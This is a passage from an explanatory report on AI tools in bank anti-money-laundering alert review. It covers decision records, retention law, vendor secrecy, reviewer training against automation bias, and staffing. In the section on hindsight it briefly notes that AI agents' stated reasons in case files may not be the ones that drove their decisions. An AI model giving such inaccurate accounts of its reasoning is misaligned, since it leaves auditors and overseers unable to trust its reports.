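| Later entries | 21 July, investigator: the customer has no contract. The decision on reporting is in a restricted file. |

Software can fill in most of this record. The reviewer types the reasons, what evidence was missing and the comment on the score, about 60 words in all.

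If the random draw had missed this alert, the file might contain only "Low score, closed". The auditors at the European bank in Gerlings and Constantiou's study had little more than that.

| What an auditor might ask | With the complete record | With "Low score, closed" |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bank know that day? | The payments up to 30 June, an old profile and no loan contract | Impossible to tell |
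| Would the model give the same score again? | The validator can run version 3.2 on the same data | Nobody knows which version or data to use |
| Did a person look at the account? | Yes, for up to 22 minutes | Unclear, since a reviewer or the software could have written the note |
| Did the score influence the decision? | No, the decision came first | For a reviewer, possibly. For software, it was the only reason |
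| Were the reasons good? | The auditor can count the withdrawals and disagree | There are no reasons to judge |

Even the complete record doesn't prove that anyone read the account history, because the times show only that it was open on a screen. A reviewer can rerun version 3.2 only if somebody kept it, and a vendor that hosts the model may delete old versions unless the contract forbids it. The bank should therefore save the values that went into each score.

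Version numbers help a bank find the alerts it needs to recheck when something goes wrong. Suppose the validator discovers that version 3.2 gave low scores to invoice fraud during the three months it was in use. If every record includes the version number, the bank can list the roughly 5,000 alerts that version closed and re-examine the ones about invoices, instead of searching all 20,000 from that year.

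It is also worth adding up the records of cases where reviewers disagreed with the AI. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the figure to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to get them.

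### Whether the law requires a record

In the United States, a bank does not have to record why it decided not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, issued jointly with four other federal agencies on 9 October 2025, confirms this. FinCEN had encouraged such notes since 2006 but never required them. If a bank chooses to keep them, a "short, concise statement" is usually enough, with more detail for complex investigations.

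The other three answers also reduce work. Cash transactions near the $10,000 reporting threshold do not on their own require a SAR, because the bank must also have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the threshold. After filing a SAR, a bank does not have to conduct a separate review to check whether the activity has continued. The old timetable for reporting continuing activity, with a second report by day 150 after the first detection, is optional. Dropping the follow-up review makes the monitoring system more important, because the bank then relies on its ordinary controls to detect that a customer is still laundering money.

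The answers don't change the law. FinCEN said it wanted to stop firms from spending resources on work that doesn't help law enforcement. Shorter explanations could save the imaginary bank, whose reviewers close about 75,000 alerts a year, about $250,000 annually. If a full explanation takes three minutes, explaining every alert takes 3,750 hours, which is the work of almost two of the bank's 16 reviewers and costs $300,000 at $80 an hour. Writing one factual sentence per alert, at half a minute each, would cost $50,000.

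Reviewers recover some of that time when the same customer triggers another alert. If an earlier note saves the next reviewer 12 minutes, colleagues must reuse at least one in four of the full explanations to make up for the time spent writing them, which seems a lot. They need to reuse only one in 24 of the single sentences, which seems likely enough, because a builder who pays for materials in cash will probably do so again next year.

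Lost time is the smaller problem, however. If reviewers have wrongly cleared invoice fraud for years, a validator cannot find out why from files marked only "closed", but "closed, invoices match the trade" repeated across hundreds of files would point to the mistake. Reviewers also lose a note written on the day, which would be their best defence if the police investigate later. FinCEN's answer is sensible about long explanations for harmless alerts, but a bank that uses it to leave out even a one-sentence reason saves little time and loses useful evidence.

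European banks will not have this choice from July 2027, when the European Union's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024) will require firms to keep a record of each assessment of a possible suspicion, whether or not they file a report. The record must include the information and circumstances they considered, as well as the result. A note reading "Low score, closed" gives the result but hardly any of the circumstances. A bank might argue that closing an alert automatically involves no assessment, but it would then have to explain how it met its duty to look for suspicious activity.

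The records must be complete and unredacted, and the firm must keep them for five years after the customer relationship ends. If a reviewer closes an alert in 2028 and the customer leaves in 2040, somebody could ask about that alert in 2045. A bank shouldn't count on being able to run a 17-year-old model, so the recorded reasons for closing the alert have to make sense without it. The European Union's *Article 78 Provision of records to competent authorities* (2024) also requires firms to have systems that let them answer the authorities' enquiries "fully and speedily".

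British rules are less explicit. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require firms to keep records of customer checks and transactions, generally for five years after the relationship ends. Guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group also calls for a record of what the reporting officer considered before deciding not to report. This doesn't cover most alerts, because reviewers close them before they reach the officer. But the FCA has criticised digital banks for giving poor reasons when they dismissed alerts, so a British bank that recorded no reasons would be taking a risk.

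### Late, copied and outdated text

For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six compliance experts described the documents they use to assess AI systems. Some said that firms might compile these documents for the assessment from business records and interviews. This isn't dishonest, but the writers know what the assessor is looking for and may also know the outcome.

Hindsight is a bigger problem in decision records. If the police ask about the building firm in September, a reviewer who closed its alert in July will be tempted to improve the note. The software should timestamp every entry and let staff add to a record but not overwrite it. Timestamps won't reveal that a reviewer saw a low score, decided to close the alert and then looked for a reason, which is another argument for asking for the decision before showing the score. Similarly, the reasons AI agents give in the case files they write may not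 be the ones that led to their decisions.

Copying is easier to detect, because a validator can sort a year's closure notes and count the identical ones. Some repetition is harmless, since notes about routine payments such as a monthly salary can use the same wording. But if "Activity in line with profile" appears in 30,000 of the 75,000 closures, the bank has far fewer reasons on file than the number of notes suggests.

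Documents about the system also go out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, reports that practitioners struggle to keep documents up to date when models change quickly, and worry that the work will turn into a compliance exercise. A compliance officer can quickly check whether a model card is current by comparing its version number with the one in the latest decision records.

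### What vendors and the law keep secret

When California's justice department asked hospitals about their decision tools, many said that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that important information was behind "proprietary walls". Vendors have some reason for secrecy, because competitors could copy a model's code and a launderer could use its weights to evade detection. Neither reason justifies withholding the facts a bank needs most, which are where the labels came from, how many cases of each crime the test included, and what changed in the last update. A vendor can disclose those in confidence without revealing the code.

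Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. Banks could do the same with a similar list, but they shouldn't take vendors' answers on trust. The California letter mentions a health AI developer that settled with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products.

The law creates the other kind of secrecy. American, British and European rules generally forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, because a launderer who knew would move the money. An innocent customer therefore can't correct a mistake. Suppose the builder's aunt lent him the money without a written contract, so the bank files a report and perhaps closes his account. The report also becomes a positive label, so the next version of the model may give higher scores to other builders with informal loans.

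The bank has the best chance to avoid this before it files the report. An investigator can ask a customer about a large loan without mentioning any suspicion, because the question is an ordinary check. The record should include the builder's answer in his own words, so that a colleague can later check whether anyone followed it up. Before the bank closes the account, someone who took no part in the first decision could search the file for evidence in the customer's favour. This is a poor substitute for a hearing, because the bank is still judging its own work.

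Keeping the reporting decision in a restricted file helps a little. If the builder complains about the closed account, the bank may be able to show him the payments that worried it without revealing whether it filed a report. He can then tell the bank about the aunt.

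## Training reviewers and hiring specialists

In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) attributes the partial understanding largely to bought-in models, which firms understood less well than their own.

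The two authorities ran the survey again in 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 39% of firms' AI systems, up from 33% two years earlier, and 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Different firms answered each time, so the trend is approximate. About a third of firms named limited transparency as a major constraint on using external AI. Managers probably answer such questionnaires, and alert reviewers at the same firms may well understand the systems less.

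Training cannot give staff facts that a vendor withholds, but British finance also has a skills shortage. Mortgage Soup's *AI revolution at risk in financial services* reports a gap of 35 percentage points between demand for AI-related skills and supply, citing the Financial Services Skills Commission, an industry body. The commission's *Annual Skills Report 2026* describes a shift from long retraining to quick courses because firms have to adapt quickly. A quick course may be enough to train a reviewer, but it is not enough to train a validator.

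### What European law now requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to every organisation that uses AI in its work, whatever the system's level of risk, so it covers a bank's alert reviewers. From February 2025 it required firms to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from firms and asking governments to encourage training instead. The European Parliament objected, and the final amendment kept a weaker duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

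Since 27 July 2026, firms have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, such as contractors. They must consider what these people already know, how they will use the system and whom it affects. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

*AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that under the new text firms need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. But the regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it causes harm. It therefore recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who attended. It suggests teaching the basics first, then the firm's own systems, then what each role requires.

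A bank could probably meet this duty with an online course and an attendance list. The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends checking whether the training met its objectives, which is harder and much more useful.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers need to know enough about a model to use its output sensibly and to notice when something is wrong. They can do their job without learning how a developer trains it.

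| Task | What a reviewer should be able to do | What specialists can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Read a score | Explain which outcome it predicts, and whose past decisions the model learned from | Check that about 30% of alerts scored 0.3 really lead to escalation |
| Know the weak spots | Name the crimes and customers for which the score is unreliable, and the evidence the model never receives | Find the weak spots and keep the list up to date |
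| Test a claim | Return to the account history, look for missing payments, and ask what evidence an innocent explanation would leave | Change the facts and run the case again |
| Report doubts about the system | Recognise a pattern of odd scores, and know who can suspend automatic closing | Find the cause and decide when the system is safe to use again |

The bank can test the first of these by asking reviewers what it means if the fictional building firm's alert scores 0.04. The score means only that staff escalated about four in every 100 similar alerts, so a reviewer who answers that the firm is 96% certain to be honest needs more training.

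One surprising score proves very little, so deciding when to report a doubt takes some arithmetic. If the model is well calibrated, two of 50 alerts that score about 0.04 should deserve escalation on average, and chance would produce seven or more less than once in 200 times. The validator can do this calculation and give reviewers a number to watch for. Reviewers shouldn't wait for seven, though, if the first three alerts that deserve escalation all involve trade invoices.

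### Practising with a system that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 conference paper by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes the experiment most relevant to training. The researchers had 24 engineering students manage the cabin air supply in a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice.

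In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice before the situation became extreme, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed faults. When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice. The first group had apparently learned more from experiencing one failure than from the warning.

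Finally, the aid diagnosed the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Practising with missed alarms had not taught students to reject a wrong diagnosis. A fifth of those who followed the diagnosis had looked at enough information to tell that it was wrong.

Bahner and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper gave people false diagnoses during training. Those people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning. But they did not check the instruments more often than the warned group when the aid gave no alert.

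Alert reviewers face both kinds of failure. A low score on a launderer's alert resembles a missed alarm, and an AI agent's recommendation to close that alert resembles a wrong diagnosis. If the skills for catching each are as separate as these experiments suggest, training reviewers only to find mistakes in an agent's case file probably won't make them more suspicious of low scores.

These were small experiments with novices, and the students took the test on the same day as the training. Nobody knows whether the benefit would last through months of harmless alerts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are compatible with that conclusion, since practice reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it.

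### Teaching people about AI

A course on language models did not protect physicians from wrong advice in a 2025 randomised trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians, who were in Pakistan, had completed the 20-hour course, which included evaluating the output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

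The physicians who received the altered advice scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, and the others scored 85%. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop in accuracy in those cases was probably about twice the 12-point average difference.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also trained all 60 participants, then gave only some of them access to a language model. Those with access scored 71%, and those without scored 43%. So the same kind of tool can greatly improve physicians' average results and still mislead them when it is wrong. If a bank introduces a course and a new AI agent together and its reviewers' accuracy rises, that doesn't show that the reviewers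 have learned to catch the agent's mistakes.

Short lessons can help some people. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, compared tutorials that differed in scope and interactivity. An interactive tutorial about the particular model being used led people who were already good at the task to rely on that model less in situations where they could do better themselves. The tutorials did not change how much weaker performers relied on the model.

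Participants found the interactive tutorial easier to understand and slightly more useful. A bank that judges its training by feedback forms might therefore consider a course successful even if it did not help the reviewers who needed it most.

Teaching people to look for an AI system's faults can also make them distrust it in general. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment with 234 people, participants examined an AI system's performance as if they were debugging it. The researchers hoped this would teach them when to rely on the system, but participants instead relied on it less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on.

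Technical expertise does not guarantee that reviewers will reject a system's wrong recommendations. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task alone, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. Data scientists who review alerts might make the same mistake.

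On this evidence, the best training for reviewers is practice with failures and a short lesson about the bank's own model. A general course on AI may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but a bank shouldn't count on it to change decisions. Better evidence may come from medicine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial, registered by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, of nudges for physicians who use ChatGPT.

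### A session with planted errors

Medical teachers have started to combine lessons about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. The imaginary bank could run a similar session for its 16 reviewers in half a day.

The session would begin with 20 minutes on what the bank's scores mean and where they are unreliable. Each reviewer would then decide 12 invented cases in a copy of the real system. Eight would have sensible scores and recommendations, and the other four would contain these errors:

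- A low score for the building firm, with no other hint that anything is wrong.
- An agent's file that leaves out ten cash withdrawals.
- An agent's file that reports every payment correctly but accepts an innocent explanation without evidence.
- A high score for a harmless restaurant after a busy weekend.

Reviewers would know that some cases contained errors, but not how many. After each case, the trainer would show the evidence that settled it, because people learn little from mistakes they don't know they made. At the end, each reviewer would write a two-line report to the validator about one suspected fault in the system.

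To measure the effect, the bank could randomly choose eight reviewers for the first session and train the other eight three months later. In the month after the first session, it would put 20 new planted cases into every reviewer's ordinary queue, ten of them with wrong recommendations. Each group would then make 80 decisions about wrong recommendations. That should be enough to detect a rise in the share that reviewers correct from 50% to 80%, but not from 50% to 60%, particularly because each group's decisions come from only eight people.

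Some of the ten should contain a kind of error that the session didn't cover. The spacecraft experiments suggest that reviewers will do worse on those, and the bank needs to know how much worse.

The bank must also check that the training hasn't just made reviewers more suspicious. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Before training, reviewers correct half of those and overturn 2% of the good ones, so they make 34 wrong decisions. Afterwards they correct 80% but overturn 10% of the good ones, so they make 103. Missing a launderer is worse than investigating an honest builder, so a bank might accept some of that increase, but it should do so knowingly. A jump in the reviewers' ordinary escalations would be an early sign that they have become too suspicious.

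At $80 an hour, the reviewers' time would cost about $5,000 for the session and about $10,000 for the planted cases afterwards. Without the planted cases, the bank would know only that 16 people had attended, though many managers would pay for the session and question the cost of the cases. Repeating the planted cases after six months would show whether the effect had lasted.

### Whom to hire

Banks can also hire people who already understand machine learning, but pay is one obstacle. In May 2024 the median American data scientist earned about $113,000 a year and the median compliance officer about $78,000, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A compliance department that wants a data scientist has to compete with technology companies and the bank's own trading desks.

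A data scientist who sits with the reviewers can investigate odd scores the same day and hear about new criminal methods before they appear in the data. But if reviewers have been mistakenly clearing invoice fraud for years, the data scientist can't tell that from the labels. A data scientist who builds the model also can't independently validate it.

Validators need some knowledge of compliance for a similar reason. A validator from the lending side of the bank is used to learning whether a borrower repaid, and may treat "escalated" as an equally reliable outcome. Someone who has worked on alerts would know it is less reliable. But people with both backgrounds are scarce, and they still need the standing to provide effective challenge.

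Some banks may prefer a go-between who explains the model to compliance staff and the staff's concerns to the developers. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, lists explaining AI and overseeing it in use among the skills most in demand. Such a person might have helped the Metro Bank committee that dropped its review of rejected records for lack of "context". But other staff may then stop learning about the model, so nobody notices when the go-between gets something wrong. The bank can check for this by asking a reviewer to apply the go-between's explanation to a real alert.

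Small firms often can't justify a full-time validator. FinCEN and four other U.S. federal agencies said in 2018 that community banks may share staff for independent testing and training. Sharing a validator costs each bank less, but the validator still has to check a large share of a small bank's alerts. If a bank's software closes only 400 alerts a year, the validator has to re-examine about 210 of them, and find no mistakes, to say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the 400 deserved escalation. Banks that use the same vendor's model could pool their results if their customers are similar enough.

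Five Dutch banks, including ING and Rabobank, tried a more ambitious form of sharing. In 2020 they founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland to analyse payments across banks, but they scaled it back in 2024 because of limits in the coming European rules. Hiring a consultancy avoids that legal difficulty, but consultants leave when the contract ends, and some also sell or install monitoring software. The bank still needs an employee who can question the consultants' report and make sure somebody acts on it.

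Professional certificates are easier to obtain than new staff. ACAMS runs the best-known anti-money-laundering qualification. The Global Association of Risk Professionals offers a certificate in risk and AI, and the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance. These certificates give staff a common vocabulary and help employers sort applications. Their exams don't test whether a candidate will notice ten missing withdrawals at the end of a working week. The physicians in the Pakistani trial also had formal training, which didn't guarantee that they would notice errors.

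### Where new investigators will learn

Investigators have traditionally started out as alert reviewers. At the imaginary bank, a reviewer decides 5,000 alerts a year, about 300 of which deserve escalation. After a year or two, the reviewer knows what a builder's account normally looks like and which explanations customers tend to be unable to document.

AI agents could remove most of that work. Suppose two agents investigate all 80,000 alerts, and people review only the 8,000 on which the agents disagree and a random sample of 2,000 others. Those 10,000 alerts are an eighth of the present number, enough work for two reviewers, or perhaps three because disputed cases take longer. When one of them retires, the bank will have to hire someone who learned the job elsewhere, but other banks will have bought agents too and so will have trained few reviewers.

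A bank also cannot assume that a little experience is enough. In the mammogram experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists to 25%, almost as low as that of beginners.

Experienced people may also lose skills they no longer use. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres where AI had begun to help find growths during bowel examinations. When they worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a relevant growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. In finance, the survey that Burges Salmon summarises uses the term "collective forgetting" for the risk that people no longer know how to step in manually when a system fails.

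The industry's proposals are still rather general. The Financial Services Skills Commission expects fewer jobs overall but continued demand for specialists, and urges firms to invest in early careers and give employees time to learn. Vendors such as Bretton AI offer experienced investigators along with their AI agents, but those investigators also learned their trade by reviewing alerts by hand.

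A bank could instead keep some alerts for trainees. The random sample alone would be poor training material because it contains only alerts that both agents would have closed, and very few would be serious. If the bank added escalated and planted cases until one in five alerts should be escalated, a trainee would see 300 serious cases in 1,500 alerts. At 24 minutes per alert, reviewing all 1,500 would take 600 hours and cost $48,000. Discussing each alert with an experienced colleague for another five minutes would cost about $10,000 of the colleague's time.

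The trainee would investigate each alert from scratch before seeing the agents' file, then compare the two. A trainee used to such a mixture may expect to find criminals too often, so the bank should also assign some weeks of ordinary alerts before letting the trainee work alone. Experienced reviewers could take a few alerts from the same queue each month to stay in practice.

The old apprenticeship didn't always teach well. A junior reviewer with a daily quota and hardly any feedback can learn to paste "no concerns" into thousands of files. Reviewers might learn more from fewer alerts, discussed properly. But the bank saves money as soon as it stops hiring juniors, and the shortage of investigators appears years later, probably under a different manager.

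The bank can find out how much it depends on the agents by switching them off for a day. If three reviewers remain and each decides 20 alerts, they will clear 60 of the day's 320. At that rate, an outage of one working week would leave 1,300 alerts waiting, with reporting deadlines running on any that prove suspicious.
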